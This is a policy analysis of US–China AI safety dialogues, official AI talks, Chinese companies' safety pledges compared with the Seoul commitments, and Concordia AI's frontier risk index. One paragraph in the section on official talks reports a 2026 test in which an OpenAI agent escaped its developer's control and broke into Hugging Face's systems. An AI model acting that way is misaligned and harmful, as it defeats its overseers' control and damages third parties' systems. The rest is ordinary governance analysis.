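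The honoured experts in the 2021 survey were about as likely as the other respondents to see an existential risk, at 72 percent against 68. So the famous signatories may be less unusual in their basic worry than their selection suggests, although BAAI, whose head later signed the pause letter, helped to recruit those experts. Selection probably distorts the picture more on whether to slow down. Zeng, the Chinese scientist whom Western advocates of a halt quote most, is also the one who most clearly wants to go slower. In 2023, people who built large models in China were considerably more likely to oppose a pause than to support one.

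## Other unofficial dialogues and their link to government talks

Several of the Chinese scientists who sign IDAIS statements also take part in other meetings with Americans, and some of those meetings are closer to government. The organisers of one such meeting say two presidents endorsed a principle that its participants had agreed on. If unofficial talks do lead to official agreements, the positions Chinese experts take in those talks are an early sign of what Beijing will accept.

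### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began in October 2019. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) names the founders as Fu Ying and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The fullest account by participants is Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar held that January. By then the teams had met 11 times. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, led the American side, and funding came from the Minderoo Foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire.

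The teams discuss military AI. In the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other before they met. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, thought the memos on how AI systems fail were among the most useful. He argued that if each side thinks the other doesn't understand these failures and will rush ahead regardless, both have an excuse to cut corners on safety, and that the memos made this excuse harder to use. His argument could apply to frontier models too, but such memos would only help if the experts' knowledge reached the people who decide how fast to go.

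The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI system causes an accident and nobody can tell whether the system is Chinese or American. At in-person meetings, Chinese and American experts played on the same team and tried to stop the accident from turning into a war. The Chinese side sometimes wrote the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most.

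In August 2024, after nearly five years of work, the teams published a glossary of AI terms. Xiao and Zhu report that the teams agreed on 25 terms but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Shared definitions matter because a promise to keep weapons under human control achieves little if the two sides mean different things by "control".

The Chinese participants were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert in Shanghai, told the webinar that current methods would not lead to AGI. But Xiao Qian of CISS said that experts in China disagree strongly about this. None of the participants' accounts mention a slowdown.

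### Other networks and meetings

The American nonprofit INHR and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, run a dialogue with participants from 13 countries, including China and Russia. It is mostly about military AI, but in May 2024 a working group began to study how AI could help people misuse biology. This work led to INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which makes 20 proposals. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, including four that are based or work in China: Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center, a biosafety centre at Tianjin University and a photosynthesis laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

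Among its more specific proposals, the working group suggested that governments make safety evaluations routine for models with dangerous biological abilities, require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and each name an institution as the official contact for other governments. It also asked governments to consider limiting open access to the weights of some biological models, and to consider binding rules where competition stops companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. These last two proposals could affect Chinese developers directly, but a government could consider them without acting. It could also follow most of the list without delaying any general-purpose model.

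In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from the leading American laboratories, which have been almost absent from IDAIS. Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin helped plan the meeting. The participants produced the Singapore Consensus, which divides safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. They argued that rivals can share some of this research without losing their advantage, much as competing aircraft makers cooperate on safety. The text is easy for a Chinese laboratory to support because the laboratory can do all the research it lists without slowing the training of its next model.

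Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chair the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). They launched it in 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a body for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), the network's first joint statement, asks researchers to think long-term, warn of risks early, advise governments and listen to the public. It contains no red lines or thresholds and doesn't mention the pace of development. Of the network's 30 expert members, 22 work at institutions in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none works at an American university. One member, Wei Kai of CAICT, also signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement. The network may help Chinese researchers get to know each other, but it isn't much of a channel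 to the United States.

A longer-running economic dialogue also touches on AI. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry discussed semiconductors among other subjects, and the two sides approved a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025).

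Senator Sanders's meeting on 30 April 2026, where Zeng gave his warning about superintelligence, was a public event on Capitol Hill. The other speakers were Xue Lan, the MIT professor Max Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Xue proposed "safe zones" in which Chinese and American researchers would work together on safety technology, recognise each other's standards and monitor risks, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Xue heads that institute, which called the event a joint warning, but its report mentions no joint text. Because Sanders is a serving senator, the meeting was closer to government than most unofficial dialogues, but he is outside the governing party and can't speak for the American government.

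### The official talks

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI. Delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the meeting went badly. According to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and blamed a lack of diplomatic preparation.

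The choice of delegates may reflect Chinese priorities as well as poor planning. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, observed at the time that most Chinese experts worried more about China's right to develop AI than about extreme risks. Chinese accounts of the Geneva meeting are more favourable. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) praises the talks in its headline but also complains about American hegemony. Two years later, an article from Tsinghua CISS credited the meeting with making AI a standing item in government talks, which is generous, because the delegations did not meet again under Biden.

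Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Then official contact on AI safety stopped. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the new Trump administration openly mocked the idea of AI safety and didn't want talks about it. Xi told Trump in late 2025 that AI had "good prospects for cooperation", according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, but no talks on AI risks followed for months.

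Trump and Xi agreed to open a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed this in general terms on 19 May (Geopolitechs, *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told NBC that the aim was to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models (quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*). Neither government mentioned slowing AI development.

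Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but the first exchange came after 18 weeks. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade negotiations that also touched on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the countries' first dialogue on AI, although their diplomats had met about AI in Geneva two years earlier. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed a way for each government to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

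Days later, at their summit in Washington, the presidents formally established the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts side by side. They are nearly identical, but the White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while China's State Council called it AI. They also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November" and the State Council "in November". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that neither text explains what counts as an incident.

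Because of that gap, nobody can tell from what the governments have published whether Washington should have alerted Beijing to an incident in the summer of 2026. During a test, an OpenAI agent got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fought off the attack with the help of an open-weight Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests. The agent had escaped its developer's control, which is what safety researchers fear, but it hadn't attacked anything in China.

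Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"). A person on the Chinese negotiating side told the account that time had been too short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The article suggested three: how to classify and grade risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to include other countries. The article also proposed consequences for a government that failed to report incidents.

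On 10 November Bessent said the Americans expected to compare methods for testing models before release and to set up direct alerts, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later the governments still hadn't said who would staff the alert channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

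Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it. There is no public sign that a separate session of the AI dialogue took place that month or that either side has used the channel.

| Date | Official step | What has come of it |
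| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | Delegations meet in Geneva | No second meeting under Biden |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons | A principle, with no way to check it |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree to open a dialogue | First exchange on 20 September, during trade talks |
| September 2026 | The governments establish the dialogue and an incident channel | No public sign that the channel works yet |
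| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree on "minimum guardrails" | No published details |

The governments have talked about AI at least once in each round of diplomacy, and the leaders have discussed it themselves. But the US treasury secretary and the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade have led the new dialogue. Their power is an advantage over the Geneva talks, but they also negotiate over tariffs and chips, so either could easily make progress on AI safety depend on other issues.

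### Did the unofficial talks lead to the official ones?

The nuclear statement of November 2024 is the strongest candidate for a link between unofficial dialogues and government talks. Kahl told the webinar that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had found they both wanted humans to control nuclear launch decisions. He was proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. Forrest went further, saying the agreement came from the glossary. Kahl and Forrest both have an obvious interest in the project's success.

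The idea could have reached the two governments through the experts' dialogue. Xiao and Zhu write that the two institutions invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments. The timing also fits, since the experts had been discussing military AI for five years before the presidents agreed.

But the United States, Britain and France had already committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, when Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon, and in May 2024 an American official publicly asked China and Russia to do the same. The idea may therefore have gone from the American government into the dialogue, rather than the reverse. That doesn't explain why China agreed. The experts may have helped by showing Chinese officials that the principle was harmless, but Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, credits the official meeting in Geneva instead, in *China-US launch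 AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

Gewirtz gives a third account, in which the Biden administration pressed China to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda. Beijing at first refused because it was unhappy about export controls, but agreed after realising that the world expected the two powers to lead and that talking had little downside. Gewirtz says the subject eventually came up, "whether we wore them down or won them over". Gewirtz worked for that administration and so also has a reason to credit it. Still, this account explains China's change of mind better than the glossary does, because it includes China's reasons for both refusing and agreeing.

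The incident channel is a closer match in wording. In May 2026 Xiao Qian proposed "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", and four months later the governments announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents. Early that September, Xiao (2026) also suggested in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that official talks cover risk classification and incident reporting, and both were on Yuyuan Tantian's list for November. However, Yuyuan Tantian had interviewed core participants in the Track II dialogues, so it may have got the ideas from them rather than from officials.

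A few matches like these are weak evidence of influence. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in the 1960s, so anyone thinking about AI accidents might suggest another. Experts also make so many proposals that some are bound to resemble later government actions. The INHR group alone made 20, and neither its proposal for DNA screening nor Xue's for safe zones appears in the September texts. A match on an unusual detail, such as a reporting deadline or a definition from the glossary, would be much better evidence, but the published agreements are too short to contain such details.

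The timing is an even bigger problem for the organisers' claim. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met about twice a year from 2019 onwards, whether relations were good or bad, so their meetings can't by themselves explain why official talks started in 2024, stopped, and resumed in 2026. Changes in Washington explain more. Gewirtz attributes the resumption to the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos model showed in April 2026, which convinced the Trump administration that the dangers were real. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, also thought before the May summit that the Americans were the ones pushing the subject.

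Government talks may also influence unofficial dialogues. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official talks matter because they give people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. Xiao complains that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that some fear that taking part could harm their future travel or their institutions. If experts need political permission to talk freely, a lively dialogue may be a sign that relations are already improving, as Rani concluded about the Cold War.

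Unofficial talks have probably affected what the governments discuss more than whether or when they discuss it. Someone who had followed the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could have guessed that China would accept human control of nuclear weapons, but not when. This supports treating experts' views as a signal. However, China gave up almost nothing by accepting the principle, and a phone line also requires little sacrifice. A slowdown would require its companies to give up a great deal, and no unofficial AI dialogue has yet predicted a Chinese concession that involved a large sacrifice.

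The Chinese experts closest to the official talks have not been asking for a slowdown either. Around the May summit, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and recommended working on narrow issues where the two countries' interests overlap. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but warned that China would not accept risk rules written by the United States alone. China would at least need a say in the rules of any American plan for a slowdown.

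### Image, information and deniability

One of sceptics' two main complaints about such dialogues is that China uses them to look responsible and gives nothing in return. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue together with maximum pressure on export controls. The Geneva talks lend this view some support, since the Chinese delegation was mainly interested in the controls. Singer favours talks but thinks the United States should reject any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

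The complaint about image fits public events better than private ones. China gets good headlines when its scholars warn about extinction on Capitol Hill or launch a network with a Cambridge academic. But Meserole recalls that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams deliberately published nothing for the first few years so that people could speak freely, which makes publicity an unlikely motive for those talks.

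The other complaint is that the dialogues help China gather information. This is partly intended. Both think tanks report to their governments, and David Edelman of MIT, who has taken part since the beginning, says one purpose is to learn where the other side is heading. The exchange may be unequal. Schneider told the webinar that the American military had published its AI policies while the group was still waiting for similar documents from China. But Chinese participants didn't need a dialogue to get published policies.

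Tests of frontier models are more sensitive. Sheehan acknowledges that learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also help someone build it. Singer would therefore let the two sides compare how they organise "red teams", which try to make models misbehave, but not share the prompts they use to extract dangerous information or the specialist biology they feed into models. Sheehan still favours sharing some methods, because Chinese laboratories test far less for frontier risks than American ones and their models could hurt people outside China. James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, would settle for principles and guidelines, and thinks the data for anything like arms control doesn't yet exist.

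Edelman tells people who doubt the value of unofficial talks that officials don't have time for "100-hour dialogues" and "50-page studies", so outside experts can do this work for them and suggest more creative ideas. Governments can then use the results or ignore them, with "total deniability". Edelman also says that the talks are based on mutual interest and don't require trust, and that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than an official one.

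This is a good defence of holding the talks, but it makes them harder to use as a guide to Chinese policy. An American who hears a Chinese expert propose a generous compromise learns that the idea isn't taboo, and perhaps that someone in Beijing wants to see how Washington reacts. The Americans can only find out whether the Chinese government would accept the compromise by raising it with officials.

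Xiao argues that politics is now a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty, and has criticised Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own, which let the Americans shape the discussion. In September 2026 Xiao also asked governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but the United States tightened its limits on advanced AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit. The presidents still agreed on their "minimum guardrails", but without published details it is impossible to tell whether the chip limits weakened the agreement.

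## The safety commitments Chinese AI companies have signed

Most people in the unofficial dialogues don't build large models, but a slowdown would have to happen inside the companies that do. Chinese companies have signed two general sets of safety commitments. Three Chinese companies are known to have signed the international set, which came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Chinese industry alliance AIIA drew up the other set, which 22 companies had signed by July 2025. Only the Seoul set includes a promise to stop work on a model if the company can't make it safe enough.

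### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The 16 original signatories included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and one Chinese company, Zhipu. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was supposed to work in four steps:

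1. The company sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable, and gives specific examples.
2. It checks how close its models are to the thresholds before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
3. It adds safeguards to keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. If no safeguards can do that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

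The last step is the most relevant to a slowdown. It applies regardless of what competitors do. It also covers development, so a company couldn't comply just by delaying a dangerous model's release.

But each company writes its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. Home governments get a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate". Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. The promise is weaker than it looks, though no other company pledge with Chinese signatories is known to be as strong.

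According to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, announced that leading companies "including from China and the UAE" had made this promise. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them at the time. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and cautions that the others didn't necessarily stay away for lack of interest. Still, a company that didn't sign after being invited is more likely to be reluctant than one that wasn't invited.

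Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported. The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, which opened three days later. DeepSeek and Alibaba still hadn't signed in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

### The Chinese commitments, clause by clause

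AIIA launched its own AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives the English text and names the first 17 signatories. They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and two state-owned telecoms groups. Three of the 17, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also signed the Seoul commitments.

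In July 2025 the CnAISDA network restated the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, reprinted CAICT's announcement along with the new text in Chinese and English.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 | Changed in July 2025? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety teams | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Name a leader for AI safety and set up specialist teams | No |
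| Testing | Test for severe risks, with internal and external red teams | Red-team models before each release or update | No |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework and report on how it is working | Disclose safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | No |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | Protect training data, user data and infrastructure | No |
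| Thresholds | Define intolerable risks and check how close models are | Set "realistic" risk baselines | No |
| Frontier risks | The subject of the whole text | Research bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Yes, now about misuse |
| Risks that safeguards can't reduce enough | Don't develop or deploy the model | Nothing | No |

The Chinese text is more specific than the Seoul text about teams, since it calls for a named leader. It also has a clause on safety measures for open-source releases, which the Seoul text lacks.

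The promises on testing look alike, but the tests have different purposes. AIIA's signatories give priority to testing a model's general reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep its promise by thoroughly testing whether its model gives sound medical and legal advice, without ever checking whether the model helps people make weapons.

The Chinese text doesn't mention the security of model weights. The omission could matter in a slowdown, because a rival that steals an unreleased model doesn't need to train one. Companies that publish their weights have less to protect, but only after release.

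The "realistic" baselines are the closest equivalent to a Seoul threshold. The Chinese is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", which could include commercial needs. Signatories don't have to publish their baselines, give examples, or explain what they would do with a model that falls short.

The most important change in July 2025 was to the commitment on frontier research. Under the December text, companies would study risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "uncontrollable elements". The July text drops all three and instead commits companies to assessing how people might abuse AI in frontier fields and preventing abuse in high-risk situations. Concordia AI noted that the new text puts slightly more emphasis on frontier safety without defining which risks it means. That is true for misuse, but the text became weaker on loss of control.

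A seventh commitment, on international cooperation, was new. It fits the overall purpose stated in the English version, which is to win the trust of "the international community". In the Chinese version, the companies want the trust of *society* instead, so at least some of the wording depended on who would read it.

### Why the promise to stop matters

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus. The company plans to publish the weights, and its engineers know that users could quickly train away any safeguards.

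If the company had signed the Seoul text and set a sensible threshold, it would have to keep the weights private, find a better safeguard or abandon the model. If it had signed only AIIA's text, it would have to test the model, take measures it considered appropriate for an open-source release, and tell the public about potential risks. It could then publish the weights with a warning in the documentation. The July 2025 wording on preventing abuse makes such a release harder to justify, but the company would still decide what counts as prevention.

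Singer suggests that red lines are missing from the Chinese text because the government wants AI to boost the economy and doesn't want to look heavy-handed after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic. Another possible reason, given the example, is that a strict promise to stop would be hardest on companies that publish their weights, as many Chinese ones do. Officials may also prefer to decide for themselves when a company must stop. These explanations are compatible, and AIIA hasn't published its reasons.

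Western observers disagree about what the similarity between the texts means. Singer sees convergence, and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one because some phrases are identical. China Media Project calls the December pledge a perfect example of "imagined convergence", in which Westerners read their own concerns into Chinese documents. Singer has the better case on routine safety work, since safety teams and red teams do much the same job in Beijing and San Francisco. But China Media Project's view is a better guide to whether the companies would slow down, because the Chinese pledge keeps the routine parts of the Seoul text and omits the part about stopping.

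The 17 signatures are also weak evidence of what the companies want. CAICT belongs to the ministry that oversees their industry, so a company would probably find it awkward to refuse, and nothing in the text would slow down a company that intended to race. Moonshot, StepFun and Meituan, which all build competitive models, are not among the 17 or the five companies that joined by July 2025, perhaps because nobody asked them. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai IDAIS statement that same month, which suggests that the company isn't hostile to AI safety.

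Singer gives a better reason to take the pledge seriously. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and wrote an earlier industry pledge, which became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this pledge also becomes the basis for binding rules, safety teams and testing before release could become compulsory for every developer. Those rules still wouldn't include a requirement on when to stop unless regulators added one.

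### What the companies reported in July 2025

CAICT later asked the signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It asked how they organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and mentioned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two best-known American safety frameworks.

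The published results are much less detailed. In July, CAICT and AIIA opened a website with short summaries of 43 common practices, about seven for each of the six commitments. Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic" and without detailed insight into any one company. DeepSeek and other large developers reported to CAICT, but the summaries don't show how many people at DeepSeek work on safety, which dangerous abilities the company tests for, or whether a test result has ever delayed a release.

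American companies' promises have led to similar complaints. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their public commitments without being asked, and that outsiders should be able to verify what they disclose. CAICT's website meets neither recommendation, because the companies were answering a request and the summaries are too general to check. The companies may have told CAICT much more in private, in which case the ministry knows more about them than the public does.

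In its July announcement, CAICT said it would next work with the signatories on disclosure, testing and verification. Tests by CAICT would be more useful than another round of summaries, because they wouldn't rely on companies' descriptions of themselves.

### Was DeepSeek missing from the second round?

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which AI Frontiers published in October 2025, claimed that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. It also claimed that DeepSeek and some other key companies were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of Chinese commitments (the July 2025 version).

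A published reply called the article highly misleading. It argued that companies hadn't signed the supposed second round because it was only AIIA's plan for future work. It also pointed out that DeepSeek and other major companies, seven months after signing the first round, had just disclosed how they were carrying it out.

The reply is probably right about DeepSeek. CAICT's announcement names no company signatories for the July text, so DeepSeek's absence is unremarkable. It attributes the text to the members of CnAISDA, whose founding members are universities, state-backed laboratories and government think tanks. Concordia AI also described the five new names on CAICT's website (Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) as joining the original 17, and did not suggest that DeepSeek had dropped out. The article may be referring to some other list, but it doesn't identify one.

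The July text reads like an updated pledge that companies hadn't yet had a chance to sign. It consists of seven commitments in the same form as the original six, which the signatories are supposed to treat as their code of conduct, so "work plan" isn't a good description either.

The reply also doesn't weaken the claim about the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek never signed them, and a company can't fulfil them by reporting to CAICT. They required Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI each to publish a safety framework with thresholds.

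A month after the article appeared, the Future of Life Institute contradicted it about Zhipu, recording that the company had published a framework and started to implement it. But the institute's next full assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), agrees with the article and lists Zhipu among the companies without a framework. The later assessment is more thorough, and the earlier entry may have relied on Zhipu's answers to a survey, as two other entries in the same table did.

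### Pledges about agents and data

The pledges since then have been narrower. In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. AIIA again led the work. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions these commitments only in passing, as part of AIIA's record on agents, and reports no thresholds or promise to stop. Soon afterwards, an agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, government agencies warned of security flaws, and AIIA began testing the cloud services that people ran it on.

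In July 2026 the China Internet Association released a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data. The first 31 companies to sign included Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). By comparison, AIIA's general commitments had 22 signatories after seven months. Companies seem to find it easier to make promises about products they already sell, and privacy is a problem their customers notice.

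CAICT also launched an Open-Source Safety Initiative in July 2025, together with Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and a UN agency. According to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025), it called on the AI community to set safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, use AI responsibly and cooperate internationally. None of these principles addresses the hard question of when a model is too dangerous to release with open weights.

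Commitments by companies outside China have also drifted away from severe risks. At the 2026 summit in New Delhi, frontier AI companies promised to help governments understand how people use AI and to test models in more languages, according to Financial Express' *Firms make frontier AI impact commitments* (2026). Both are useful, but neither concerns the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul two years earlier.

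### Who has published a framework

The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit that organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, so it judges companies by a demanding standard. Its 2026 index covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded the companies.

| Company | Signed Seoul? | Published framework? | Grade for frameworks |
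| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

All five American companies have published a framework, and none of the three Chinese ones has. Mistral, a French company and one of the original Seoul signatories, hasn't published one either, 16 months after the deadline, so the failure isn't limited to Chinese companies. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI.

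The experts gave Zhipu and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams, the first thing AIIA's signatories promise. ByteDance has since set up a safety department, according to an October 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The experts gave little weight to the signatures, and one dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The index also criticises all three Chinese companies for leaving extreme risks to the government, which it calls "complete passivity". A company that waits for government instructions won't slow down on its own, but it might do so quickly if told to.

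Tsinghua CISS points out that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Zhipu both spoke publicly in 2026 about safety evaluation and responsible deployment as AGI approaches. Neither company has put what they said into a document that outsiders could hold it to.

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, which never signed the Seoul commitments, published the closest Chinese equivalent of the safety frameworks they call for. Its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI, sets red lines and earlier warning signs for seven kinds of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems. The laboratory offers it as a guideline for developers of general-purpose models. A Chinese company that wanted to keep the Seoul promise could therefore start from this text, so lack of expertise is not much of an excuse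 for failing to produce a framework.

American companies have been better at publishing frameworks than at keeping the promise to stop. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding commitments of its own with recommendations for the whole industry. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors release risky systems without similar safeguards. The Seoul promise has no exception for what competitors do, though the companies can cite the clause that lets them change their approach if they explain why.

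This lowers the value of any future Chinese signature. If DeepSeek signed the Seoul text, then judging by the American record, it might publish a framework and loosen it once stopping would hurt its business. A Chinese executive could also fairly ask why their company should promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do when the leading American companies no longer make that promise.

In October 2025 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No other head of a company in the index, including the American companies, signed it. Together with the Seoul commitments, this makes Zhipu the Chinese developer with the most explicit promises to stop. But Zhipu has not published a threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell what would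 make it stop.

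## What Chinese companies do: safety tests and release decisions

Zhipu hasn't published a threshold at which it would stop, but in August 2026 it held back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks, citing safety. The delay was public, and anyone with enough computing power can download most of the leading Chinese models and test their safeguards. This evidence is harder to fake than a signed pledge, because a pledge that changes nothing inside a company won't change its models' test results.

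### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, has compared Chinese and foreign models since late 2025 on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each field, Concordia AI scores a model's dangerous abilities and its safety, for example how reliably it refuses harmful requests. It combines the two scores into a risk index that rises when a model becomes more capable and falls when its safeguards improve.

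As a simplified example, suppose the index were a model's ability score multiplied by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model that scores 60 and answers 10 percent of them would have an index of 6. If its successor scored 80, a third higher, and answered 40 percent, the index would be 32, more than five times as high.

*10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, an early summary of the results, found that the highest index any model had ever reached rose in a year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. This measure can never fall, and one careless developer can raise it while all the others improve. The GPT and Claude models were among the most capable but had consistently low indices in all four fields. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then declined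 in some fields, including cyberattacks, so these companies had probably improved their safeguards.

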